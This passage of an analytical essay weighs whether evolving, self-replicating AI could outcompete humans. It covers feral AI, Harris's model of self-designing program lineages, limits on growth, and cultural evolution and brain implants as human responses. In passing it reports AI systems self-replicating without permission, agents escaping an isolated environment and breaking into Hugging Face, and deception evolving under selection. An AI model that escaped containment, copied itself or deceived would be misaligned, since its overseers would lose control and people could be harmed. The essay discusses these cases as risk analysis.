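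Both sides think feral AI would be hard to eradicate. Any incomplete attempt would spare the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey.

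Boudry acknowledges an exception in a footnote, which is that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction near the end of the last ice age. He sets it aside because those animals were no match for an intelligent species with technology, whereas feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones. But these extinctions resemble the scenario in the fitness argument more closely than parasitism does, because in both cases one side is far more capable than the other. Human safety would then depend on domesticated AI systems remaining loyal and at least as capable as the feral ones.

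Despite these disagreements, the two sides recommend similar precautions. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under centralized human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian research institute, describes the control they want as "absolute and complete".

### Evidence of selection so far

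The best evidence that software can evolve selfishness comes from artificial worlds. Boudry describes one called Tierra, in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no human choosing among them. Over many generations, parasites appear that exploit other programs, then parasites of those parasites. Tierra is a closed environment and its programs are tiny, so it shows what blind selection can do in software but not how close today's AI systems are to evolving this way.

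Commercial AI is closer to breeding. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, selects one, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tests the result. Some of the changes make the agents better at improving agents. Müller and colleagues see such methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine success, so humans still decide what counts as fit. That seems right, although humans no longer choose the individual changes.

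Humans are also handing some of the design work to AI. Boudry and Friederich wrote earlier that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. According to Harris, AI systems now play a substantial and increasing role in designing their successors, although humans still control the computers.

There is also some evidence that AI systems can reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite Pan's 2025 finding that AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They add that these abilities did not come from evolution, though they would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

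In 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing. For escaped agents to evolve, they would also have to leave copies that differ from one another and pass those differences on.

Selection among AI systems is therefore already happening, if selection includes breeding. AI lineages that sustain themselves without people are still only a possibility, though some of the parts they would need already exist. Rana and Singh want regulators to look for those parts directly, with an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model.

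### Harris's tree of programs

Even under selection, fitness may not rise. The belief that it must rise goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who proved in 1930 that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average, so it never falls. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5.

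The theorem does not apply when offspring differ greatly from their parents, as they do when an AI system designs its own successor. Harris built a model for this case. It starts with one program, which designs one or more successors. Each of these designs successors of its own, and so on without end, so that all the programs form a branching tree in which no design ever recurs. Two sets of numbers determine what happens:

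- Each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors. Humans don't control these probabilities, because they depend on how the program works.
- Each program has a fitness. Humans do control this, because they allocate the computing resources, and they might, for example, reward programs that do well on a test.

The amount of each program in the next generation follows from its parent:

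amount of child = amount of parent × fitness of parent × probability that the parent designs this child

A program's own fitness does not determine how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, A's line grows to 3 units in the next generation and stays there. B's line is still at 1 unit in that generation but doubles every generation after that. B's line is larger by the third generation, and by the tenth A's line makes up less than 1% of the total.

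Harris measures these long-run prospects with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's lineage multiplies per generation. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. Here it is 1 for A and 2 for B. If a lineage has a lower exponent than its rivals, its share shrinks toward zero, whatever its early success. A child's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the child's.

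Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". A virus with very high fitness can lose to one with lower fitness if most mutations ruin the first but hardly affect the second. Likewise, an AI system that does very well on today's tests might be bad at designing successors.

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and designs a successor with a fitness of 1, which designs one with a fitness of 0.5, and so on toward zero. Harris admits this seems odd, since an AI system would presumably try to design something better than itself, but the model makes no assumption about what programs try to do.

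The result is different if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, an exact copy that only ever makes exact copies of itself. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies and the other 90% are the worse successor.

| Generation | Average fitness without locked copies | Average fitness with locked copies | Share of locked copies of the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
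| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.71 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.92 | 93% |

In the first generation, the original program leaves 2 units of offspring, of which 0.2 are locked copies with a fitness of 2 and 1.8 are successors with a fitness of 1. Their average fitness is (0.2 × 2 + 1.8 × 1) / 2 = 1.1. In the next generation, the average falls to 0.81. But the locked copies of the first program keep doubling while everything else grows more slowly or shrinks, so they soon make up most of the population and the average returns toward 2.

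Harris proves more generally that if fitness has an upper limit and every program's chance of producing a locked copy is at least some fixed positive number, average fitness approaches the highest value any program in the tree can reach. Developers come close to meeting the condition on locked copies if they archive the weights of every model and bring back an old one whenever a new one performs worse than hoped.

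The highest reachable value may not be high. In the example it is 2, which the first program already had, so selection only undid the damage from bad designs. The theorem shows that a population will find and keep the best designs in its tree, but it doesn't predict how good those designs are. Harris's result that rewarded deception evolves along with ability follows from the same theorem.

The model supports the second premise only under certain conditions, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. In the model, a program's fitness never changes, whereas real customers may abandon an AI system that satisfied them last year when something better appears. The programs also don't communicate, borrow code from other lines or respond to what humans do. Humans appear only as the people who hand out resources, so the model can't show whether AI systems would compete with them.

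### What "without bound" could mean

Fitness can rise forever and still have a ceiling. In another of Harris's examples, the fitness of the best program rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on over successive generations. Each increase is half as large as the one before, so fitness never reaches 2.

Some evidence suggests that improvements within a single type of AI design become harder to find. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares changes to AI designs with biological mutations. Among language models built on the transformer, the design behind most current ones, later descendants show a narrower range of effects than early ones. In both AI systems and living things, the more optimized a system is, the larger the share of changes that make it worse. A newer family of designs gave mixed results. Even if the pattern holds,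 engineers can escape it by switching to a new type of design, so it indicates a ceiling for each family but perhaps not for AI as a whole.

In Harris's model, if fitness had no upper limit and every program kept at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, the total population would eventually grow faster than any exponential curve. This could happen even if a large part of the population had a fitness of zero at any given time, because a few extremely fit programs would outweigh all the earlier ones. No real supply of chips could keep up with such growth, so the resources that AI systems use can't literally grow "without bound".

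Energy sets one limit on AI growth. Suppose AI systems use 1% of the world's electricity, their electricity use grows 50% a year, and the supply grows 3% a year. They would use all of it after ln(100) / ln(1.5 / 1.03), or about 12 years. From then on, their use could grow no faster than the supply, however clever they became. Engineers could keep adding instances on the same supply for much longer by making each one more efficient. These added instances would put no direct pressure on humans, but operators who earn more from each unit of electricity can afford to outbid households for it.

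Hardware also slows growth, because every running copy of an AI system needs a chip, and chips need factories, mines and power lines. These take years to build, though the delay would shrink if machines did more of the building. Hendrycks's claim that an AI system could multiply without limit is nearly true only of the file that contains its weights.

Demand may set the lowest limit of the three. Operators currently run AI systems because somebody will pay for the work, and each additional copy is worth less once the most valuable work is done. In Harris's terms, humans would stop allocating resources to more descendants long before the electricity ran out. This limit applies only while humans are the customers. If companies run by AI bought mainly from one another, their demand would no longer depend on what people wanted. Military demand may not level off either, since each side wants more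 than its rival has.

The fitness argument does not require "unbounded" growth. In the model of two competitors, where each AI instance takes half as much from humans as another human would, humans with a capacity of 20 billion survive as long as AI capacity stays below 40 billion. If AI capacity levels off at 60 billion, humans die out unless they raise their capacity by more than half. If it levels off at 200 billion, they have to raise it more than fivefold.

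A ceiling protects humans only if it is low enough for them to match, and physical limits are probably far too high for that. If AI systems could use all the energy and land on Earth, they would eventually stop growing, but by then humans would have nothing left to live on. Humans would also have to catch up in time. A human population that could eventually support itself against 60 billion AI instances would not benefit if it died out before gaining that ability.

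## How culture and engineering raise human fitness

The culture objection is that the premise of fixed human fitness is false. People in 1700 had much the same brains as people today, yet the world now feeds about fourteen times as many people, and a much larger share of children survive. If fitness depends on what people know and build as well as on their bodies, it has already risen a great deal without anyone redesigning the brain.

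### The objection in premises

The objection has no standard statement. Researchers who study culture have supplied most of the material for it, but they were explaining the human past, not answering predictions about AI. Writers on AI tend to make part of the case or to combine it with other proposals. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People survive and multiply with the help of their tools, knowledge and institutions, so human fitness depends on all of these.
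2. Tools, knowledge and institutions can improve while the brain stays the same.
3. Human fitness can therefore rise without neural change, and a model that treats it as fixed is wrong.

Neural change means a change to the brain's inherited or engineered design. Learning to read alters connections in a child's brain, but it doesn't count as neural change, because that child's own children will be born unable to read. If ordinary learning counted, the objection would fail, since nobody acquires culture without learning.

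The first premise counts the power of machines toward human fitness. A critic might object to this, but no human population lives without tools. Similarly, nobody measures the fitness of a hermit crab without its shell, because no hermit crab lives that way for long.

The conclusion contradicts Moravec's claim that human fitness is practically fixed. It is compatible with Farmer and Belin's view that culture can raise the fitness of humans with unmodified brains a lot, but not indefinitely. It doesn't specify how quickly human fitness can rise, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to displace humans. History supports the two premises much better than it supports the claim that humans can keep up.

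### kh's human path

The closest thing to a published defense comes from kh, who writes on the forum LessWrong. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, kh argues that for at least the next hundred years, people should make humans more capable instead of building AI systems smarter than humans. In a footnote, kh says the improvement should happen "biologically and culturally/educationally".

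kh asks readers to imagine having to replace themselves with something more intelligent. They could take a course in linear algebra, have gene therapy that changes a single variant to one that helps them learn, or train a new mind from scratch to take their place. kh thinks the first two are far better, because the person is still there afterwards. The culture objection relies only on the course, since gene therapy of this kind would be neural change.

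kh has even designed a flag for the cause, and describes it in a collection of notes that opens with *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*. A white star, with rays at the angles of the limbs of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, covers the red eye of HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*. The star represents humanity remaining more capable than AI "by banning AGI development and by carefully self-improving". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

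kh's position depends on the ban. kh expects that AI systems superhuman in every way would by default make human beings "completely insignificant", and never claims that self-improvement alone would let humans keep up. So kh rejects the premise that human fitness is fixed, but largely accepts that unrestrained AI would outcompete humans.

Most of kh's reasons concern values. Slightly modified humans would probably keep roughly the values humans have now, and they would join existing families, universities and governments, which would give those institutions a reason to continue. But several reasons bear directly on whether ordinary people could hold on to resources:

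- Even very capable humans would be expensive to raise and would need about as much food as anyone else, so people of average ability would remain worth employing.
- All humans need roughly the same environment, so it would be hard for the most capable to make the planet unlivable for the rest.
- A law that stopped swindlers from taking the property of a future Einstein's parents would naturally protect the Amish too.
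- Inventors would still earn much of their money by making humans more capable.

Copyable AI systems would weaken all four protections. They would cost little to copy, could run in places where people can't live, and might pay inventors to improve machines instead. The list therefore mainly describes what protects ordinary people while all their competitors are human, rather than showing that humans can win a race against AI.

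### How culture accumulates

Cultural evolution is change in a population's knowledge, skills and norms as people copy, alter and drop them. It becomes cumulative when each generation improves on what it inherited, until the result is beyond what one person could have invented. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork were preceded by a series of worse versions. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed much of the theory. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* summarizes their view that people of modest intelligence, by inventing and selecting practices over generations, can fairly quickly produce adaptations "far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent".

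Culture depends on accurate copying. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and a learner gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of learning the whole technique is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If better teaching raises the accuracy per step to 99%, the chance rises to 82%, and people can preserve much longer techniques. Having more learners also helps. At 95% accuracy, the chance that at least one of two learners gets everything right is 59%, and with ten learners it is almost 99%. The others can then copy whoever succeeded. Better schools and larger communities can thus preserve more knowledge without changing anyone's brain.

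Culture may raise human fitness with little help from individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide that cooks remove by lengthy soaking and toasting. Amounts too small to taste can still cause serious illness over the long term, so a clever cook who skipped a few steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time. Such practices survive because people copy them faithfully without knowing why they work, and a cook who dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary could cause serious harm.

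Boyd, Richerson and others consider cumulative culture the key human adaptation, a view called the cultural niche hypothesis. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists it among several competing explanations of human evolution, including one that emphasizes manipulation and alliances within groups and another that emphasizes long-distance running. The culture objection needs only the less controversial claim that human populations accumulate useful knowledge, so it doesn't depend on the hypothesis being right about why humans evolved as they did.

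Specialization lets a society know more than any of its members. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe a "social ratchet", in which people divide up tasks so thoroughly that they can't go back. They trace it to hunter-gatherer camps, which cooperate with unrelated people and often exchange members. This partly answers Farmer and Belin, who emphasized how little of a society's culture one brain can absorb, since a surgeon, for example, doesn't need to know how to make steel. But specialists still have to understand one another well enough to work together, so specialization postpones this limit without clearly removing it.

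### Dams, soil and cities

Two ideas from biology seem to support the premise that fitness depends on more than bodies, though one is weaker support than it first appears.

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that a gene's effects extend beyond the body of the animal that carries it. A beaver's dam creates a lake where the beaver can travel and feed safely, and genes that lead to better dams spread for the same reason as genes that lead to better teeth. The dam is therefore part of the beaver's phenotype, the set of traits its genes produce.

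Dawkins has resisted calling cities and computers the extended phenotype of humans. The concept applies only where differences in genes explain differences in the structure, and genes for building don't explain why one architect's building is better than another's. Beaver dams are extended phenotypes, so they improve only as fast as beaver genes do. The fitness argument would apply quite well to a species whose only tools were extended phenotypes in Dawkins's sense, because that species' fitness would rise only at the speed of genetic evolution.

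Niche construction fits the human case better. In their 2003 book of that name, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman describe how organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection they and their descendants face. Earthworms, for example, have bodies poorly suited to dry land, but they work the soil until it suits them. Their offspring inherit the improved soil as well as their parents' genes. The book calls this ecological inheritance.

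Humans inherit a lot this way. A child born beside an irrigation canal benefits from it without learning how to dig one, and clean city water protects people who have never heard of bacteria. Such inheritance requires less of the brain than learned skills do, which is useful to a species whose brain isn't changing. But people can also construct a worse niche. Farmers who irrigate badly can leave so much salt in the soil that their grandchildren can't grow crops in it.

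### Has culture overtaken genes?

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood think culture is replacing genes as the main force in human evolution. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they ask whether humans are undergoing a change like the origin of multicellular life or of insect colonies, in which a new level of biological organization emerges. Researchers disagree about how far humans have gone in that direction. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring says their review of the evidence found that culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution.

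This difference in speed can reinforce itself. *Not by Selection Alone*, a review of research on how genes and culture interact, describes Waring and Wood's idea that one system of inheritance may "crowd out" the other. For example, once short-sighted people can buy eyeglasses, poor eyesight barely lowers their fitness, so natural selection no longer strongly favors genes for good eyesight. People then depend on opticians and will look to technology for the next improvement.

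If this is right, the fitness argument is based on the wrong kind of human improvement, slow genetic change. But the theory also implies that fitness gained through culture can be lost with it. A short-sighted population that lost its opticians would be worse off than one that had never had any. And if societies are becoming the new individuals, their interests may differ from those of their members, just as a body often does better when some of its cells die.

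### The record in numbers

World population is the simplest long-run measure of culture's effect on human fitness. The figures below follow common historical estimates, and the early ones are rough. For 10,000 BC, just before farming, estimates range from about 1 million to 10 million.

| Year | World population | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5 million | – |
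| AD 1 | 250 million | 0.04% |
| 1700 | 600 million | 0.05% |
| 1800 | 1 billion | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1.65 billion | 0.5% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 0.8% |
| 2000 | 6.2 billion | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 1.1% |

The human population grew more than 1,600-fold in 12,000 years without a matching increase in brain size. Scientific American's *The Future of Man* reports that the days of rapid increase in human brain size are "long over", judging by fossil skulls from the past several thousand generations. Skulls from the end of the last ice age held brains at least as large as today's average of roughly 1,350 cubic centimeters.

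The growth rates look small beside those of an AI lineage, partly because people were usually close to the limit of what their land could feed. At that limit, absolute fitness is about 1 however good the technology, since any surplus soon turns into more people. Over those 12,000 years, the change was mainly a rise in carrying capacity, which determines whether humans survive in the model of two competitors.

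Engineers can sometimes raise human carrying capacity quickly. In the early twentieth century, the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch found a way to make ammonia, the basis of most fertilizer, from nitrogen in the air. By common estimates, crops grown with this fertilizer now feed nearly half of humanity, so this one process has nearly doubled that capacity. In the model, a doubling kept an AI population from displacing humans, at least until the AI systems improved again.

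People also got better at staying alive. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do. Populations can also grow while health gets worse. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers they replaced, but their fields supported far more people per square mile, and that was enough for farming to spread.

Comparisons with other apes are more dramatic but weaker as evidence. The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* puts human success at more than 10,000 times that expected of a typical great ape species. But human brains are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so this comparison can't separate the effect of culture from that of the brain. The comparison over 12,000 years separates them much better because it stays within one species.

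### Genes changed too

The record of population growth doesn't perfectly separate the effects of culture from those of genetic change, because human genes kept changing after farming began. The best-known example is lactase persistence. Most mammals, including most humans, stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. In several populations with a long history of dairying, genetic variants that keep the enzyme active into adulthood have become common. If changes like this caused most of the population growth, the record would be poor evidence that human fitness can rise through culture.

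The history of dairying suggests that culture came first and gave people much of the benefit of milk, and that genes added to it later. Lactase persistence, the genetic trait that lets adults digest milk sugar, was of little use until people kept cattle. Richard Evershed and colleagues found in 2022 that Europeans had been using milk for thousands of years before the trait became common, around 1000 BC. People could make yogurt and cheese, which contain less milk sugar than fresh milk.

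This pattern seems to be common. Fogarty and Otto note in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* (2024) that much recent human evolution is linked to cultural practices such as horticulture, large-scale agriculture and medicine. They show with models that cultural traits can also alter how efficiently selection acts on genes. Culture is therefore better understood as a second system of inheritance than as part of the environment, like the climate.

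Lactase persistence affects the gut, not the brain, and the objection is only that the brain can stay the same. A critic would need to show that brains changed in ways that mattered. Brain size alone can't rule this out, since genes might alter how people learn without altering the size of their brains. But the fastest population growth happened too quickly for genetic change in the brain to explain much of it. The population nearly quadrupled between 1900 and 2000, in about four generations. *Trust and Cooperation*, which discusses how shared knowledge evolves, makes a similar point about the dramatic changes in civilization over the past 10,000 years.

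### Fewer children, more power

If fitness means leaving more descendants, the fitness of rich societies has been falling for decades. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average has fallen from about 5 in the early 1960s to about 2.2, and most rich countries are well below replacement.

South Korea is an extreme case. In 1960 it was poor and its women had about six children each. Since then, income per person has risen more than twentyfold, and Korean companies have become among the world's most important chipmakers. In 2023 the birth rate fell to 0.72 children per woman. The forum post *Demographic Collapse* works out what would happen if the rate stayed at 0.7. Since every child has two parents, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren.

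By head count, then, South Koreans went from very fit to very unfit while becoming far more powerful. Britain is an earlier example of power growing out of proportion to numbers. In 1900 it ruled an Indian population about seven times the size of its own, although British birth rates had been falling since the 1870s. The two populations had the same kind of brain but differed in weapons, ships, money and organization. This strongly supports the first premise of the objection, but it also shows that a population with less of these advantages can end up ruled by one with more.

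People can learn from one another to have fewer children. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Richerson and Boyd's observation that beliefs spread if the people who hold them are more likely to survive "or more likely to achieve social prominence". Suppose 100 adults want small families and have 50 children in total, while another 100 want large families and have 150. If children learned the small-family norm only from their parents, the share of people holding it would fall from half to a quarter. But if a third of the other 150 children also adopt it from teachers and employers they admire, 100 of the 200 children hold it, and the share is still half. So a culture can spread even when its members have few descendants.

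### Hanson on cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that cultural evolution is humanity's "superpower" but argues that people have broken it. He thinks this problem is worse than falling birth rates, which are a symptom of it. He says a culture will drift into harmful habits if selection is too weak for how fast the culture and its surroundings change, just as a driver will leave the road if they react too slowly for the speed and the curves.

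According to Hanson, selection was strong enough three hundred years ago to keep cultures fit. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. They often faced war, famine and disease, and when one went wrong, its neighbors soon replaced it. Since then, nation-states have reduced these cultures to a few hundred, which have largely merged into a single global elite culture. Activists change its norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth. The main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates, which takes centuries to have an effect.

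Hanson exempts technology and business practices, because individuals and companies can vary these on their own and copy whatever works. The problem is norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as those about marriage, status, education and family size. The premise that tools, knowledge and institutions can improve therefore holds up well for tools, by Hanson's account, but institutions can also get worse, and better tools won't necessarily make up for that.

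Hanson expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, which double every twenty years, to eventually dominate the world's population. If such groups number 2.5 million people today, they would reach 8 billion in about 230 years, after between eleven and twelve doublings. This assumes that throughout that time they don't start having fewer children or losing more of them to the surrounding culture. A commenter on one discussion of Hanson's argument thinks that liberal groups would split off from them long before then.

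The same discussion, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, covers whether any of this is a problem for humanity. One objection is that selection is working as it should if a culture with too few children gives way to one with more. Hanson answers that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to keep Christianity from replacing it. That gives members of the culture a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole would become less fit, unless the decline in innovation is real.

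*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, finds this the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on growth models such as one by the economist Charles Jones. The basic idea is that if each person contributes the same number of new ideas every year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, innovation never quite stops, but the total of all future ideas is limited to this year's number divided by 0.01, or a hundred years' worth at the present rate.

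The result changes if ideas per person rise by at least 1% a year, because the yearly number of ideas then no longer falls. In an interview that the essay quotes, Boyd and Richerson give reasons to expect such a rise. Scientific institutions have made discovery far less dependent on population than it was in villages, and formal education exposes each person to many more ideas. Boyd adds that in a well-known model by Henrich, technology either grows forever or collapses depending on population size, but that a larger population brings diminishing returns once the model accounts for complicated skills taking longer to learn. He would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of ten billion.

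Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Jones writes that the model's results "are not a forecast". The essay also points out that innovation has been so uneven through history that population can hardly be the main cause. Jones's model seems a fair warning about a population that shrinks for centuries, but it doesn't show that innovation will stop in the next century.

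Hanson also doubts that cheap human-level AI will arrive before innovation runs down. The essay calls this view pessimistic, and AI progress since then has made it look even more pessimistic. But machines that keep innovation going wouldn't necessarily raise human fitness, since their discoveries might mainly help other machines.

Hanson now places some of his hope in AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that people who won't let capitalism reshape human families might let it reshape the cultures of AI systems, where competition could be strong enough to end cultural drift. He worries that people might prevent this by requiring AI systems to stay aligned with human culture. A commenter asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". This objection is decisive for people who want humans to keep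 their place, because Hanson's proposal would repair cultural evolution by giving up the restraint that keeps AI systems useful to humans.

The alternatives are unattractive too. Hanson mentions breaking the world into many insular groups, which would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease, which he concedes would be terrible. People might also try to steer culture deliberately, but a commenter on Hanson's post *the end of culture* objects that a company can decide who belongs to it and what it is for, while a modern society can't easily agree on who should steer or what would count as success.

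### Which kind of fitness the objection needs

Biologists often care about a gene's relative frequency, or how common it is compared with its rivals in the same population. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, one critic uses this measure to reject the claim that humans are an evolutionary success, because people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. The critic describes a gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than others, though each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. The gene spreads until every member of the species has it, even if the species then dies out.

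The example is sound, but it also shows why we should judge a contest between humans and AI systems by how humanity as a whole fares, rather than by the relative frequency of a gene or custom among humans. Humans and AI systems have no common gene pool, and a human gene or custom can replace all the alternatives while leaving humanity as a whole weaker.

Head count is better but still misleading. By that measure, South Korea was at its fittest when it was poorest. A world of eight billion people in traditional farming communities would also look as fit as today's, although it would have far fewer resources to defend its land against a rival. Hanson expects these communities to become rich eventually, but that might take longer than AI systems need to expand.

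The culture objection therefore depends on effective human fitness. People's total holdings matter here, not just holdings per person. If each generation is 35% as large as the last and generations are 30 years apart, the population shrinks by about 3.4% a year. Holdings per person then have to grow by about 3.6% a year to keep the total constant. Fast-growing economies have sustained that rate for decades, but never for centuries.

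Fitness also depends on persistence, because "maladaptive lineages go away", as Hanson writes. A society whose numbers keep falling will eventually have too few people to run its power stations and courts, however rich they are. Supporters of the objection have to show that human numbers will eventually level off, but not that humans will outbreed AI systems, which would be hopeless. Leveling off may require changes in norms, and Hanson thinks people are much worse at improving norms than tools.

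Over the next few decades, birth rates probably matter much less than what people own and control. Even with its very low birth rate, South Korea will have tens of millions of people in 2050, whereas an AI lineage that grows 50% a year would be more than 10,000 times its present size by then.

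## Whether keeping up requires changing the human brain

When culture raised human fitness in the past, people were competing with other humans, who had the same kind of brain. In competition with AI, the brain itself may hold people back. Farmer and Belin thought so, and people who agree often conclude that humans will have to redesign their brains or merge with AI. Before judging that conclusion, we have to define what counts as changing a brain, since learning also changes the brain in one sense.

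### What counts as neural change

For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. In readers, a patch of the left visual cortex responded strongly to written words, and people who had learned to read only as adults showed much the same response. Learning to read does alter the brain, but it does so by putting existing tissue to a new use. The patch can't have evolved for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until recently.

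A change is neural if it alters the genes or the development that build a brain, or if engineers add, replace or rewire the brain's working parts. Ordinary learning, better food and better schooling don't count. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

| Case | What happens to the brain | Neural change? |
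|---|---|---|
| Learning to read | Existing tissue takes on a new task | No |
| Keeping a notebook | Ordinary learning | No |
| Using an AI assistant | Ordinary learning, perhaps with some loss of unused skills | No |
| An implant that moves a cursor | Electrodes read some of its signals | Borderline |
| An implant that helps with memory or reasoning | A machine does part of its work | Yes |
| Embryo selection | Parents choose among naturally occurring genomes | Yes, in the next generation |
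| Uploading | A program replaces it | Yes |

Some philosophers would dispute the entry for the notebook. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that if a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as others rely on memory, the notebook is part of his mind. Even if they are right, the notebook doesn't change the design of his brain.

The cursor implant is borderline because it does the job of a mouse. A headset that read the same signals through the scalp would do the same without surgery, so what a device does matters more than whether it sits inside the skull. Embryo selection doesn't alter any existing brain, but it does change which brain designs the next generation inherits. An upload would count as changing the brain even if it kept all of the original person's memories and habits, because its speed and ease of copying would come from the new hardware.

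### The case that brains are the bottleneck

People act on information slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior, from typing to playing video games, conveys about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of 1,024 squares on a screen conveys 10 bits.

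Working memory is small too. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that it holds about four unrelated items, whereas a language model can use hundreds of pages of text at once. People also need about two decades to grow up and learn a profession, and the training is getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade, which he attributed to the growing amount they had to learn first. When experts die, other people have to learn what they knew from scratch, because nobody can copy a trained brain.

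Biology makes these limits hard to remove. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about whether the limits of brains apply to AI, lists several obstacles. Larger brains use more energy and have to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Signals also travel slowly along nerve fibers, which makes large brains slow. AI hardware has limits too, but childbirth doesn't restrict its size.

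These limits restrict how much AI work a person can understand and check. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them spent on decisions and checks that only people can make. If AI systems did everything else instantly, the project would still take 10 days. A rival that skipped those steps would finish at once. The better AI gets, the more a company gains by leaving people out, and this is the strongest reason to think that unmodified humans can't keep up.

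### Merging with AI

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued in interviews that people with phones are already cyborgs, but that their thumbs are far too slow. He has argued that a direct connection to the brain would let humans and AI work as one, and that without it humans might end up like house cats, dependent on much cleverer beings. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Silicon Valley uses this name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

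Vance's article is about Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The implant records activity in his motor cortex, and software translates this into cursor movements. Arbaugh can again play chess and send messages on his own, which has changed his life. But he still reaches an AI system through a screen, like everyone else, so Vance's description of him as having AI "fused right into his brain" overstates what the implant does.

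Millidge, who compared AI systems with bacteria, has made a more detailed case for merging. Brains and AI models are both large neural networks that learn mostly by finding patterns in unlabeled data, and Millidge thinks they represent the world in similar ways. If so, fairly simple software could translate between them, and the only fundamental obstacle would be how much data an implant can read and write. People could then load skills directly into their brains and share thoughts without first putting them into words. Millidge expected this to be feasible within a few decades and considered it necessary for human survival.

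The translation may be harder than this suggests. Signals from individual neurons drift, so the software that decodes them gradually becomes less accurate. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to deal with this. Some decoders now last weeks instead of days, and some users need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. But these decoders only have to recognize which way a person wants to move a cursor. An abstract thought might be much harder to read, and writing a skill into a brain might be harder still.

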